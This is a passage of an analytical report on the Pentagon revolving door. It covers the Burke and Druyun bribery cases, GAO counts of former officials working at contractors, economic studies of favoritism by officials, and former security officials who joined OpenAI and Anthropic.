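Robert Burke, previously the Navy's second-highest officer, commanded its forces in Europe and most of Africa from 2020 to 2022. Next Jump, a New York workforce training company, ran a pilot program for a small part of the Navy until July 2019. The Navy ended that contract and told the company not to contact Burke directly about contracts.

In July 2021 Next Jump's two chief executives, Charlie Kim and Meghan Messenger, met Burke in Washington anyway. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired U.S. Navy Admiral Sentenced to Six Years in Bribery Scheme* gives the government's version of what followed. The three agreed that Burke would steer a contract to the company in return for a job, and then use his position to help it win a much larger contract. That December he ordered his staff to award Next Jump $355,000 to train people under his command in Italy and Spain.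 He then promoted the company to another senior admiral, who did not give it a contract.

Burke retired in 2022 and joined the company that October at $500,000 a year, with options on 100,000 shares. By January he had earned about $125,000, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Admiral Convicted of Bribery Over Post-Retirement Job Offer*. He had tried to conceal the arrangement much as Druyun had, by giving the Navy the false impression that the job talks began months after the award. He also did not truthfully report the arrangement on his ethics disclosure forms.

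A jury convicted Burke in May 2025 of bribery, conspiracy, concealing material facts and violating section 208. That September the judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay $322,850 in restitution, nearly the full price of the contract, and to forfeit another $86,748.

The executives' first trial, in 2025, ended with a hung jury. At the second, jurors deliberated for about six hours and acquitted both of bribery and conspiracy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Next Jump Co-Chiefs Acquitted of Bribing Four-Star Navy Admiral* (2026). Law360's *How 2 Execs Won Extraordinarily Rare Navy Bribery Acquittal* (2026) reports that the defense argued the executives had intended no crime and had relied on Burke's misleading assurances that they could properly discuss a job and a contract at the same time.

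One jury convicted Burke of bribery, and another acquitted the executives accused of bribing him. Each jury had to decide what the defendants in front of it had intended, and Burke's rank affected the two trials differently. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Robert P. Burke* (2025) describes him as the Navy's chief ethics officer, and the judge found it hard to believe that someone in that role did not know his ethical duties. For the executives, the same title made it more believable that they had trusted him. Slides from their lawyers, Gibson Dunn's *CEOs and Counsel Speak* (2026), include testimony about his ethics role and mention a witness who said that Burke could not have forced a contract through even if he had wanted to. The slides are the winning side's selection of the evidence. The witness's claim would not have cleared Burke,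 because an official can commit bribery by agreeing to a corrupt trade that he cannot carry out.

Burke appealed. At an April 2026 hearing, one appeals judge said she could not understand why prosecutors had asked to cut 45 minutes from the recording of his interview with investigators, Dreid reported in *DC Circ. Quizzes Gov't On Ex-Navy Admiral's Bribery Case* (2026). By July his lawyer was also seeking a pardon from President Trump. The court later upheld the convictions despite a potentially prejudicial error in the jury instructions, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Navy Admiral's Convictions, Cites Atty Error*.

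### What the favors were worth

Boeing offered Druyun $300,000 for her first year, including the bonus. The tanker lease would have cost $20 billion, most of it for the aircraft. The favor to Boeing was the amount above a fair price, which Druyun did not specify in her admission. Even an excess of a tenth of one percent would have come to $20 million, more than sixty times her first-year package.

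Her relatives' jobs probably explain Druyun's conduct better than the money does. According to the court records, their employment influenced her decisions, and she awarded the C-130 contract to Boeing a year before she began discussing her own future there. She had also already accepted a job at Lockheed, and she told Sears in Orlando that the pay there was similar. She could have earned about the same legally by taking that job.

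Burke's starting salary, by contrast, was larger than the whole contract, so the contract alone could not have covered it. Prosecutors explained this by pointing to the second deal, to train a large part of the Navy, which one of the executives allegedly valued in the "triple digit millions". Next Jump would then have been paying for an introduction to the rest of the Navy. But the figures would also fit a company that just wanted a famous admiral and would pay for one, so prosecutors needed other evidence of what Burke had agreed to.

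### What prosecutors had to prove

Druyun's offense was easier to prove than Burke's. Prosecutors had to show that she conspired to discuss a job with a company while taking a substantial part in its business with the government. The e-mails, the calendar and the record of the October 22 meeting could prove this even if she had bargained hard for the Air Force throughout. Her favoritism came out afterward, when she admitted it.

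Bribery requires proof of a corrupt trade, so Burke's jury had to find that he agreed to let the promise of a job influence his official acts. His lawyers wanted the judge to tell jurors that mixed motives were not enough unless corruption was his "primary purpose". The judge refused, finding no precedent that required it. Mixed motives matter here because an official who wants the job may also believe in the product, and several commanders praised Next Jump's training.

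The penalties also differed. In Sears's plea agreement, both sides agreed to start at level 6 on a federal sentencing scale that runs to 43, and prosecutors could still argue for four more levels because of harm to the government. Burke received five years on his section 208 count alone, more than six times Druyun's sentence, for a contract worth a tiny fraction of hers. But Druyun had pleaded guilty to a conflict of interest, while Burke had gone to trial and was also convicted of bribery.

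Both cases are small compared with Operation Ill Wind, the largest investigation of Pentagon procurement fraud in the 1980s. It began in 1986, when a Virginia contractor reported that a consultant had offered him a competitor's bid information for cash. Agents tapped telephones for many months before they searched offices across the country in June 1988. Prosecutors charged more than 60 contractors, consultants and officials, and the government collected $622 million in fines, restitution and other recoveries. Melvyn Paisley, a former Boeing executive who had become an assistant secretary of the Navy, received four years in prison for bribery and related crimes. Much of the trade was in inside information passed through consultants. The participants had to keep talking to one another, so wiretaps worked well. Congress passed the first version of the Procurement Integrity Act in 1988.

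### The official who only hopes

Druyun could have done Boeing the same favor without committing the crime that sent her to prison. She could have said nothing to Sears in August, agreed to the same inflated price in the hope that Boeing would be grateful, and called him the day after she retired. Section 208 would not have applied, because she would not have been negotiating with Boeing while she handled its business. A bribery charge would also have failed, because nobody would have promised her anything.

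The C-130 contract came close to this. Druyun had no job talks with Boeing when she awarded it in 2001. Section 208 did not apply to her daughter's job either, because the daughter was an adult. Prosecutors had already caught Druyun over the tanker negotiations and could question her about everything else, which is how they learned that gratitude had influenced the award.

If an official favors a company because he hopes to work there but never discusses a job with it, prosecutors have no offer or negotiation to cite. The file will contain only his technical reasons for preferring the company, so the small number of convictions is weak evidence of how often this happens.

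## Counting former Pentagon officials at defense contractors

Auditors and campaigners have counted the former officials on contractors' payrolls, which is easier than observing favoritism. GAO has done this for Congress since the 1980s. Its counts show how many people could have done a favor or asked for one. GAO did not investigate whether they did, and it has not shown that hiring former officials biased any Pentagon decision.

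### The forms that most people didn't file

In the 1980s the law required many former officers and senior civilians to tell the Pentagon when they went to work for a defense contractor. GAO checked how many of those with security clearances had filed the required form.

GAO's *DOD Revolving Door* (1986) covered almost 12,000 people who had left the Pentagon for contractors in 1983. More than half were exempt from reporting their jobs because they didn't work at a major defense plant, and only about 30 percent of the others had filed reports. GAO's *DOD Revolving Door* (1989) found about 6,600 former Pentagon staff at contractors in fiscal 1986 and 1987. The law required 4,900 of them to report their jobs, and 1,450 did, again about 30 percent. The Pentagon had not used all its powers to make the rest comply, and it could not work out the filing rate for people without clearances.

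Regulations required former employees to report whether they had worked on major weapon systems both at the Pentagon and at the contractor, but the Pentagon's form had no space for the answer, so even a completed form could be of little use.

Contractors also had to file reports, but GAO's *DOD Revolving Door* (1990) found that these reports left out some former officials. Congress repealed both reporting requirements in the mid-1990s, when it introduced the one-year compensation ban. After that, the Pentagon had no regular way to learn which contractors its former officials had joined.

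### The 2008 study

GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008) used Pentagon personnel files rather than relying on people to report. The auditors started with the 1.86 million people who had left between 2001 and 2006 and picked out 35,192 whose posts could bring them under the post-employment rules. This group included all generals, admirals and senior civilian executives, as well as middle-ranking officers and civilians whose jobs the Pentagon classed as acquisition work, such as program managers and contracting officers.

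The auditors then compared Social Security numbers with the income forms that 52 contractors had sent to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Each contractor had received more than $500 million in Pentagon contracts in fiscal 2005. To count only recent hires, the auditors dropped anyone the same contractor had already paid in 2003.

The auditors found 2,435 former officials working for the 52 companies in 2006, or about 7 percent of the 35,192. Seven companies employed 65 percent of them. Only 177 were generals or admirals, while 83 percent were middle-ranking acquisition officials, well below Druyun or Burke. The total leaves out smaller contractors and people hired before 2004. It may also miss consultants paid through their own firms, because the auditors searched for personal tax records.

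GAO also asked the companies to identify these former officials. The companies reported 1,263, or 52 percent of the number in the tax records. FedEx refused to take part, but it employed only 16 of the officials missing from the companies' count.

The study's two most quoted figures are estimates from a sample, unlike the 2,435 and the 1,263, which are direct counts. GAO randomly chose 125 of the 1,263 people the companies had identified and asked their employers what these people had worked on before and after leaving the Pentagon. From the answers, GAO estimated that at least 422 former officials could have been working on contracts belonging to their old agency, office or command, and that at least nine could have been working on the same contracts they had overseen or made decisions about.

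Those figures are 33 percent and 0.7 percent of the 1,263 officials the companies identified. They are not shares of all 2,435, because the sample could include only identified officials. GAO published only the low end of each estimate's margin of error because the companies' lists were so incomplete. If the missing officials had similar jobs, the larger figure would rise to about 800, but nobody knows whether they did. The estimate of nine is especially uncertain. It probably rests on very few cases, since 0.7 percent of the sample of 125 is less than one person.

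Working on a former office's contracts does not imply wrongdoing either. Anna Cole would belong in this group if she lawfully helped Lab B prepare an Army bid from behind the scenes. The companies told GAO that some of the sampled officials were giving this kind of help, and that others had finished their cooling-off periods or were on different projects. For instance, 20 former Navy officials in the sample worked on Navy contracts, but their employers said none worked on a project they had been responsible for in the Navy. The companies had an interest in giving reassuring answers. GAO identified no violations, but it had not designed the questionnaire to detect them.

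A payroll count based on tax records can show that a contractor paid a former official, but not whether the official broke the law. In a case from the same period, a retired rear admiral pleaded guilty in 2007 to signing a contract proposal for his new employer and sending it to his former command within a year of leaving. The Navy threw out the bid, and a judge sentenced him to a year's probation and a $15,000 fine.

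### The 2021 study

GAO repeated the tax-record match with data for 2019. It also asked the companies for their own lists again, and ten supplied them.

| | 2008 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Year examined | 2006 | 2019 |
| Contractors | All 52 above $500 million in Pentagon business | 14 of the largest above $500 million |
| Senior and acquisition officials who left over six years | 35,192 | 100,660 |
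| Those working for the contractors | 2,435 (6.9%) | 1,718 (1.7%) |
| Generals and admirals among them | 177 | 75 |
| Officials the companies identified | 1,263 of 2,435 (52%) | 816 of 1,149 (71%) |

The total fell by 29 percent between the two studies, and the share of departing officials who joined these contractors fell by three quarters. These declines don't show that movement from the Pentagon to contractors slowed, because the 2021 study left out several companies that mainly sell services and had employed many former officials. Three of them, Science Applications International Corporation, Booz Allen Hamilton and CACI, employed 643 former officials in 2006, nearly as many as the drop of 717 in the total.

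The share fell mainly because the pool of departing officials almost tripled, even though fewer people left the Pentagon overall. Only 1,689 of the 100,660 people in the pool were senior officials, so nearly all the growth was in people classed as acquisition staff. The Pentagon may have classified many more jobs as acquisition positions.

Counts at individual companies moved in different directions. Boeing's rose from 91 to 160 and General Dynamics' from 207 to 287. L3 had 241 in 2006, but the larger company formed by its merger with Harris had only 168 in 2019. Mergers make even these comparisons unreliable.

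GAO's 2021 study did not check whether former officials' new work was related to their old duties. The estimates of 422 and nine, which describe the workforce of 2006, have therefore not been updated.

People who cite the 2021 study often claim more than it found. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April 2023, a speaker described the 1,700 as senior officials "using their DOD contacts on behalf of the defense industry". GAO had no evidence about how they used their contacts, and only 102 of them had been senior officials. Some of the others may have been cost analysts who had no further contact with their old offices.

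The 14 companies included no frontier AI labs. A repeat of the study could also exclude them, because a lab whose only Pentagon business was a 2025 award with a $200 million ceiling would fall below the $500 million threshold.

### What the Pentagon did about it

In 2008 GAO suggested that companies winning a contract should name the former officials who had worked on the bid and certify that they were obeying the post-employment rules. Senior Pentagon ethics and purchasing officials told GAO that linking former officials to particular contracts would be valuable and fairly cheap. The Pentagon can't repeat GAO's analysis because a confidentiality law prevents it from obtaining the tax records GAO used.

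The Pentagon adopted only the certification. Since 2011, a company bidding for a contract has had to state that, as far as it knows, the former officials who will work on it are complying with the rules. The company does not have to name them. GAO considered its recommendation implemented, although the Pentagon had also decided not to require further statements during the contract.

By 2021 the statement was out of date because it did not mention the lobbying limits in section 1045. Pentagon officials told GAO that these limits did not belong there, partly because they originated in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. GAO recommended that the Pentagon assess whether to add them. The Pentagon agreed and, according to GAO, began changing the regulation on September 15, 2021, six days after the report came out. The contract provision, *Representation Relating to Compensation of Former DoD Officials*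 (2022), has included section 1045 since September 2022.

The Pentagon has therefore done what GAO recommended, but the statement's reliability depends on the company's records. In the 2008 study, 15 of the 30 companies that answered questions about sampled employees could not produce an ethics opinion letter for any of those employees. Practice seems to have improved since. All eight weapons makers that answered the 2021 survey said they required the letter from new employees with restrictions, though GAO did not test their answers. In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to narrow section 1045, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more*.

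### Counts by outside groups

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) looked for people in more visible jobs. Its *Brass Parachutes* (2018) found 645 instances in which the 20 largest contractors had hired former senior officials, military officers, members of Congress or senior congressional staff as lobbyists, directors or executives. Nearly 90 percent of these hires were registered lobbyists.

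Lobbyists have to disclose their clients, so they are easier to find than program managers who join engineering teams. POGO's count is therefore more complete for people whose job is to influence the government, but it leaves out most of the middle-ranking staff in GAO's totals. POGO also counted instances rather than people, so a lobbyist with three of the contractors as clients appears three times.

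A study for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a more restrained foreign policy, examined only the highest military rank. Hartung (2023) found that 26 of the 32 four-star generals and admirals who retired between June 2018 and July 2023 went to work for the arms industry. That is 81 percent, compared with 1.7 percent in GAO's 2021 study. Both figures can be right, because four-star officers are much more sought after than contracting officers and the two studies counted different kinds of work. Hartung included advisers, consultants and people at financial firms that invest in the industry, at any company, while GAO counted people paid by 14 companies.

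Hartung's figure is useful because it includes the officers who did not join the industry. But 32 people are a small group, and the percentage counts an occasional adviser the same as a full-time executive. The figure shows that a four-star officer can expect offers from the industry, and so has a reason to stay on good terms with contractors before retiring, but it can't show how many officers did so for that reason.

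GAO's counts leave out members of Congress and congressional staff, even though Congress decides how much the Pentagon can spend and on what. *The defense revolving-door, Silicon Valley edition* (Mecklin, 2026), written for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, maps the links between the two congressional armed services committees and more than 100 contractors, consultants and lobbyists. Over a decade, 21 lawmakers who had served on the committees and 10 senior staff members became contractors or lobbyists for the industry, according to Responsible Statecraft's summary, *31 ex-lawmakers, staffers joined military firms in past 10 years*. For example, former representative Mike Gallagher became an executive at Palantir, and Christian Brose, a former Senate committee staff director, is chief strategy officer at the autonomous weapons maker Anduril.

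Mecklin told Responsible Statecraft that the mapping was the most direct explanation he had seen of "why the defense budget always goes up". A list of 31 people can't support that claim, because it doesn't show how many lawmakers and staff left the committees without joining the industry, or whether those who joined had voted or advised differently from those who didn't. Wars and rivalry with China also push up military spending.

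The mapping is more useful for finding individual conflicts of interest to investigate. Chris Vieson, a former staff director of the House committee, is a registered lobbyist for Saronic, which makes unmanned boats. In 2026 he also joined a national commission that advises Congress on the future of the Navy, including its use of unmanned systems. To find out whether Saronic has influenced the commission's advice, an investigator would have to compare his positions with those of members without such clients.

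## Studies that measure whether job moves change official decisions

To test whether a job move affected official decisions, researchers can't just count the people who moved. They have to compare how officials treated a future or former employer with how they treated everyone else. Economists have made such comparisons for patents, securities cases, government contracts and share prices. Some found signs of favoritism and others didn't, partly because they measured different things.

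The main obstacle for these studies is selection, because companies may hire people who already agree with them. Suppose ten Army officers test models from Lab A and Lab B. Five honestly prefer A's model and five prefer B's, and two years later each lab has hired two of the officers who preferred its model. All four rated their future employer's model above its rival's, but none of them changed a score to get a job. A researcher who looked only at those four would see apparent favoritism in every case. Officials also contribute to selection, since an officer who admires a lab's engineers is more likely to apply there.

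### Patent examiners and the law firms that hired them

Studying patents avoids much of this problem. Each examiner decides hundreds of similar cases with little supervision, and the US Patent and Trademark Office assigns applications almost at random within small specialist units. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them. They used lists of licensed patent practitioners to identify which examiners had left and who had hired them. Nearly all the employers were law firms, which file applications for inventors and pay much better than the patent office.

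The study compares an examiner's decisions on applications from the firm that later hired her with her decisions on other firms' applications. It also adjusts for how well the hiring firm's applications did with other examiners. So neither an examiner's generosity to all applicants nor a firm's unusually good applications can explain the result.

Patent examiners who later left for law firms granted about 67% of applications from firms that did not hire them, compared with about 76% to 79% from the firm that did. The difference is roughly 8 to 12 percentage points, and the strictest comparison gives the lower figure.

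The extra patents don't seem to have gone to better inventions. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents. Examiners also gave these firms broader rights. Applicants typically have to add about 65 words of qualifying language to their broadest claim during examination, but future employers had to add 11 to 14 fewer.

Selection could still explain part of this if firms hired the examiners who had been most lenient toward them. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore excluded the hiring firm and looked at other firms in the same ZIP code, which had not hired the examiner and so could not have picked her for her leniency. An examiner who takes a job at one firm probably considered its neighbors too. In the strictest comparison, those neighbors received about five extra patents per hundred applications.

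The favoritism averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private-sector hiring and 7.4 points in weak years, though an examiner's honest opinion of a firm should not depend on the economy. Examiners who later left the patent office were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they tended to find work, while examiners who stayed showed no such preference.

The main remaining doubt is about motive. Neighboring firms may have similar clients, and Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that an unspoken understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern as an explicit deal. But their study is the best statistical evidence that officials may favor a company merely in the hope of a job, which prosecutors can almost never prove.

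### Tough lawyers at the securities regulator

Evidence from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seems to point the opposite way. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) examined whether the agency's trial lawyers who later moved to private practice had been more lenient toward companies. The published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, covers 336 lawyers and 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007.

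SEC lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the agency tended to be more aggressive, and were more willing to refer cases to the Justice Department and name chief executives as defendants, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012). This fits the "human-capital" theory, which holds that officials earn good jobs by showing ability. The researchers also found some evidence that lawyers curried favor, but this was not the main pattern.

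In the New York Times article *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight accepted the study's findings but said that former SEC employees had contacted current ones long before investigations reached litigation. If an SEC lawyer quietly dropped an investigation to please a law firm, there would be no lawsuit, so the case would not appear in the study's data.

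Unlike Tabakovic and Wollmann, who compared how each patent examiner treated different firms, deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers with one another. A lawyer could be tougher than her colleagues overall and still go easy on the one firm she wants to join.

The patent data suggest that an examiner can be both skilled and lenient toward a future employer. Patents from examiners who later left received 6 to 9 percent more citations than their colleagues' patents, except for those they granted to future and prospective employers. Elisabeth Kempf's study of 245 credit analysts at Moody's found a similar pattern. Investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts, but each bank was also more likely to hire analysts who had been lenient toward it. A lab could therefore truthfully say that it hired a general for her ability even if she had favored it.

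### Contracts before and after a hire

*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) is more relevant to defense buying because it studies government contracts. It traces the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 companies between 2000 and 2018, looking for earlier jobs at 187 federal agencies. The Pentagon was the largest source of recent officials. In an average year, about 6 percent of the companies had someone in a top position who had joined within two years of leaving the Pentagon.

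Emery and Faccio used timing to separate two explanations for why companies hire officials. Contracts should come before the hire if the job is a reward for them, and after it if the company wants the official's knowledge or contacts. For each company and agency, they compared contracts around the time of the hire to those at least three years earlier. They also adjusted for the company's general growth and for changes in what the agency bought from the industry.

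In the year after a company hired someone who had recently left government, its chance of winning a contract from that person's former agency was 2.2 percentage points higher. That is a large increase, because the average chance of a company winning a contract from a given agency in any year was only 2.75 percent. Companies saw no such increase after hiring officials who had been out of government for more than two years.

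But the chance of a contract was also 2.1 points higher in the year before the hire, which is what a trade of favors would produce. Emery and Faccio doubt that such trades explain the earlier rise. It was smaller and no longer statistically significant when they compared the companies with similar ones that had made no such hire. They also found no sign of an earlier rise among presidential appointees who left after an election, although these officials had the power to do favors and knew they might soon need a job.

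The test on presidential appointees is weak evidence against trades, because its margins of error are so wide that it could have missed an effect larger than the one for all hires. It also leaves out the program managers and contracting officers who run most purchases, because they are not presidential appointees. Most of the former officials in GAO's payroll counts came from this middle level, and few of them would appear in a database of directors and senior executives. A handful of trades like Druyun's could also be in the data without noticeably changing the average.

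Selection works differently here because expected sales may cause the hire. A company that expects to sell more to the Army has a good reason to hire someone who knows the Army. Emery and Faccio themselves think companies tend to recruit from an agency when they expect to do more business with it.

The more worrying result is that companies with a recent former official in a top position negotiated a higher price after winning on 2.1 percent of their contracts, compared with 0.86 percent for other companies. Their increases were also larger. The difference appeared in fixed-price contracts, which agencies normally use for simpler work, so it probably doesn't reflect harder projects. A company might bid low to win and then rely on the former official's knowledge of how the agency handles requests for more money.

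In *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025), a summary for general readers, Emery and Faccio put the cost at nearly $30 billion over the period. In the journal article, they estimated that these renegotiations raised a contract's value by an average of 3.38 percent. They multiplied this by the $813 billion in contracts that the companies with recent former officials had signed, which gives $27.5 billion.

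This total is very rough. It applies an average across millions of mostly small contracts to the full dollar value. Large contracts had price increases more often, but the increases were much smaller in percentage terms. A higher price may also pay for extra work the agency wanted.

In *Regulatory capture in public procurement*, Asai, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2021) found evidence from Japan consistent with a trade of jobs for contracts. They linked officials' moves to contractors with the contracts those companies won, and compared each company with itself over time. Companies won more government work as they hired more former officials. Lasting differences between companies, such as size or reputation, can't explain this result, but changes within a company might still partly explain it. For example, a new product could help a company win contracts and also give it a reason to hire.

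*How Firms, Bureaucrats, and Ministries Benefit from the Revolving Door* (2026), which covers the first post-government job of every former Japanese civil servant, found that high-ranking officials from the elite economic ministries were more likely than others to join for-profit companies and brought those companies measurable gains. Asai and colleagues conclude that the exchange involves more than a deal between one official and one company. Ministries also benefit from finding posts for retiring staff, because the prospect of a well-paid second career helps them recruit people to modestly paid government jobs. The official who awards a contract may therefore not be the one who gets the job, and a study that follows individual officials could miss the connection. The Japanese evidence applies to the Pentagon only if an American command or office also benefits from where its people go next.

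### What share prices can show

The studies described so far follow people leaving government. Luechinger and Moser (2012), in *The Value of the Revolving Door*, mainly studied people entering it. They collected the announcements of Senate-confirmed Pentagon appointees under six administrations, from George H. W. Bush to Barack Obama, and found 85 cases in which the appointee had recent ties to a publicly traded company.

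For each case they calculated an "abnormal return", which is the part of a share's movement that the wider market doesn't explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

They estimated *a* and *b* from the share's returns before the announcement. For example, if a company's shares normally rise 1.2 percent when the market rises 1 percent, but rise 2 percent on such a day, the abnormal return is 0.8 percent.

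The average abnormal return on the day of the announcement was 0.82 percent, or $164 million for a company worth $20 billion. It was 1.2 percent when the appointment was more surprising, and it was larger for the most senior posts. The same calculation for dates 30 to 150 trading days before each announcement showed no abnormal return. Prices also rose when the appointee had already left the company, so investors' approval of an executive's departure does not by itself explain the gains. When nominees withdrew or died, shares fell by 0.52 percent on average, but with only 13 cases this could be chance.

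Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn, not what an official went on to do, and investors can be wrong. Luechinger and Moser acknowledge that their results don't prove wrongdoing, but say it is hard to think of explanations other than conflicts of interest.

That goes too far. Luechinger and Moser adjusted for movements in the company's industry, so the gains don't just reflect hopes of higher defense spending. But an executive from an AI lab who sincerely believes the Army should use language models for planning would raise the lab's expected sales even if she never favored it over a rival. Investors have also not always reacted to well-known ties. Luechinger and Moser cite a 2006 study by Fisman and colleagues that found no significant reaction in the shares of companies connected to Vice President Dick Cheney when important news about him broke.

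*The value of the revolving door*, the version Luechinger and Moser published in 2014, adds evidence that companies with such connections won more procurement business. Procurement awards are closer to official decisions than share prices are, but these companies could have won more business because their products were better.

### What happens when the law closes the door

If officials care about later jobs, they should try to avoid rules that restrict those jobs. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses payroll records for 22 million federal employees to test this. Some post-employment restrictions apply only to people whose base salary is above a set level. Without the rule, the number of employees should change smoothly around that level, but the paper finds more people than expected just below it. This suggests that officials gave up pay to avoid limits on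 their later jobs. The pattern was strongest at agencies with broad regulatory powers. Generals can't avoid the one-year ban by accepting lower pay, because it applies to them by rank.

A 2007 law barred former congressional staff who became lobbyists from contacting their old offices for a year, but only if they had earned at least 75 percent of a lawmaker's salary. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that staff salaries afterward clustered below that threshold.

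These salary patterns show that people value a future in industry, but not that anyone did a favor to secure it. Kalmenovitz and colleagues therefore also estimated how officials' conduct would change under different rules. According to *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary from Drexel University's LeBow business school, abolishing all the restrictions would make regulators almost 3 percent more lenient and cut companies' compliance costs by about $340 million a year. Tightening the rules would reduce the supply of people willing to work for the government by only 0.14 percent.

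Former Pentagon officials complained to Levine and colleagues that ethics rules scare off recruits, but the researchers couldn't measure the effect. The second estimate suggests that the government as a whole would lose very few people under a ban. But it is an average across the federal workforce, and an engineer with an offer from a frontier lab has far more to lose from a ban than most federal employees do. The leniency estimate is also ambiguous, because rules that cost companies less may be a favor to them or simply better rules.

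Emery and Faccio point to more direct evidence from state insurance regulators, where Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva found that laws restricting commissioners' moves into the industry led to stricter oversight. Emery and Faccio also found that late hires bring no extra contracts, but this is weak support for a two-year cooling-off period. The typical late hire had been out of government for 14 years, so the result is little evidence of what happens in the third year.

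### How far the findings apply to defense buying

Luechinger and Moser's study is the closest match by agency, since all of its appointees worked at the Pentagon, but it measures decisions least directly. Emery and Faccio measure contracts, and the Army, Navy and Air Force signed the largest share of them by value. But the study's main results are averages across all the agencies, and they count each contract equally, whether it is for office supplies or a fighter aircraft.

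Two other studies examine defense contractors and reach different conclusions. *The Lion's Share* examines an unexpected surge in defense spending and reports that companies that lobbied received contracts about a third larger than those of companies that didn't, with similar results for companies with politically connected directors. The gains went mainly to companies that were less able to support the Pentagon efficiently, which is hard to explain by expertise. But the data could not establish cause and effect. Wang (2014), in *Political Connections of the Boards of Directors and Department of Defense Contractors' Excessive Profits*, found that excess profits were smaller at contractors with politically connected boards, the opposite of what one would expect from corruption. Political connections also cover more than past work at the Pentagon.

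Of these results, the SEC one is the least applicable to Pentagon buyers. An SEC trial lawyer can show her ability by winning public cases against the kind of firm that may later hire her, while a Pentagon buyer has no comparable public way to show ability.

The patent study's 8 to 12 extra grants per hundred are also a poor guide to how often an official would bias a large weapons purchase, because those purchases usually involve teams of evaluators and higher-level reviews. Unlike an official choosing between two labs, who has to turn one down, an examiner can please several possible employers at once, because granting one firm's application doesn't require rejecting another's.

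But the patent result may apply quite well to testing AI models. A tester may make many technical judgments with little supervision, and can pass one lab's model without failing another's. A tester who also hopes to work for one of the labs is in much the same position as a patent examiner.

None of these studies measures moves between the Pentagon and frontier AI labs. Emery and Faccio's data end in 2018, seven years before the Pentagon's $200 million awards. In the closest recent work, Eliet-Doillet studies whether venture capital firms hire former officials for skills or favors. She warns that broad bans could keep young technology companies from getting expertise they lack. To repeat the patent test for AI, researchers would need each tester's individual scores and a record of where the testers later worked.

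## Former security officials at OpenAI and Anthropic

Officials began joining frontier AI labs too recently for the statistical studies to cover them, so the evidence comes from individual careers. The best-known case is Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general who ran the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American eavesdropping agency, from 2018 until February 2024. He also led U.S. Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in computer networks. He joined OpenAI's board of directors in June 2024.

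### Paul Nakasone on OpenAI's board

OpenAI (2024) gave security as its main reason for appointing Nakasone. The company had to protect its supercomputers, its customers' data and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. It also hoped he would help it learn how AI could detect cyberattacks on hospitals, schools and banks. He immediately joined the board's new Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations on critical safety and security decisions for all of OpenAI's projects. According to Roytburg (2024), in *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision to put a former NSA director*, the committee took over from an earlier safety team that OpenAI had disbanded after several of its leaders quit.

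A former NSA director knows better than almost anyone how a foreign intelligence service would try to steal model weights, but critics worried about what the NSA might get in return. Edward Snowden, who leaked the agency's documents in 2013, called the appointment a "willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". A day later he warned that AI combined with two decades of stored surveillance data would put "truly terrible powers in the hands of an unaccountable few", The Decoder reported. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected mass surveillance to become AI's biggest application, so he saw "some solid logic" behind hiring a former NSA head, according to Okemwa.

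Nakasone's record gave critics some grounds for concern. Before leaving the NSA, he wrote an op-ed in favor of renewing Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, as Peters noted. Section 702 lets the agency collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, and the agency also picks up some Americans' messages. But Snowden was reacting to Nakasone's past career, since Nakasone had not yet had time to do anything at OpenAI. An agency could also seek data about the company's users through a legal order. Responsible Statecraft objected for a different reason: it saw the committee as OpenAI's attempt to repair its reputation for safety, and argued that the company should not use safety concerns to push such an appointment through.

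An ally on the board would matter more for decisions the law leaves to the company, such as whether to release a model or how closely to work with intelligence agencies. The Washington Times (2025) described Nakasone as a facilitator between spies and AI companies, but gave no examples. The committee he joined has power, at least on paper. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee can in effect stop the release of a model.

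In September 2026 OpenAI added Paul Christiano to its board and the same committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). Christiano had been a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models for the federal government. The patent study suggests watching moves like this, from a testing agency to a company whose products it may test. Christiano had worked at OpenAI before, but he also founded a nonprofit that works on keeping AI in line with human interests, so he could well make the committee stricter.

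*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes months of private talks about encryption. VandeHei reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break it. He also reported that the administration asked them to pause that work and that intelligence officials feared China might steal it. Nakasone, an OpenAI director who used to run the NSA, would understand that fear but might also accept the agency's judgment too easily. No evidence so far links him to OpenAI's response. The conflict-of-interest law that makes serving officials step aside doesn't cover a company director's loyalty to his old agency, so OpenAI would have to ask him to step aside itself.

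Nakasone's cooling-off periods have ended, the one-year ban on contacting his former agencies in early 2025 and the two-year ban on lobbying senior Pentagon officials in early 2026. He may now lobby the NSA for OpenAI, except about contracts and other specific matters he personally worked on.

### Dan Driscoll's move from the Army

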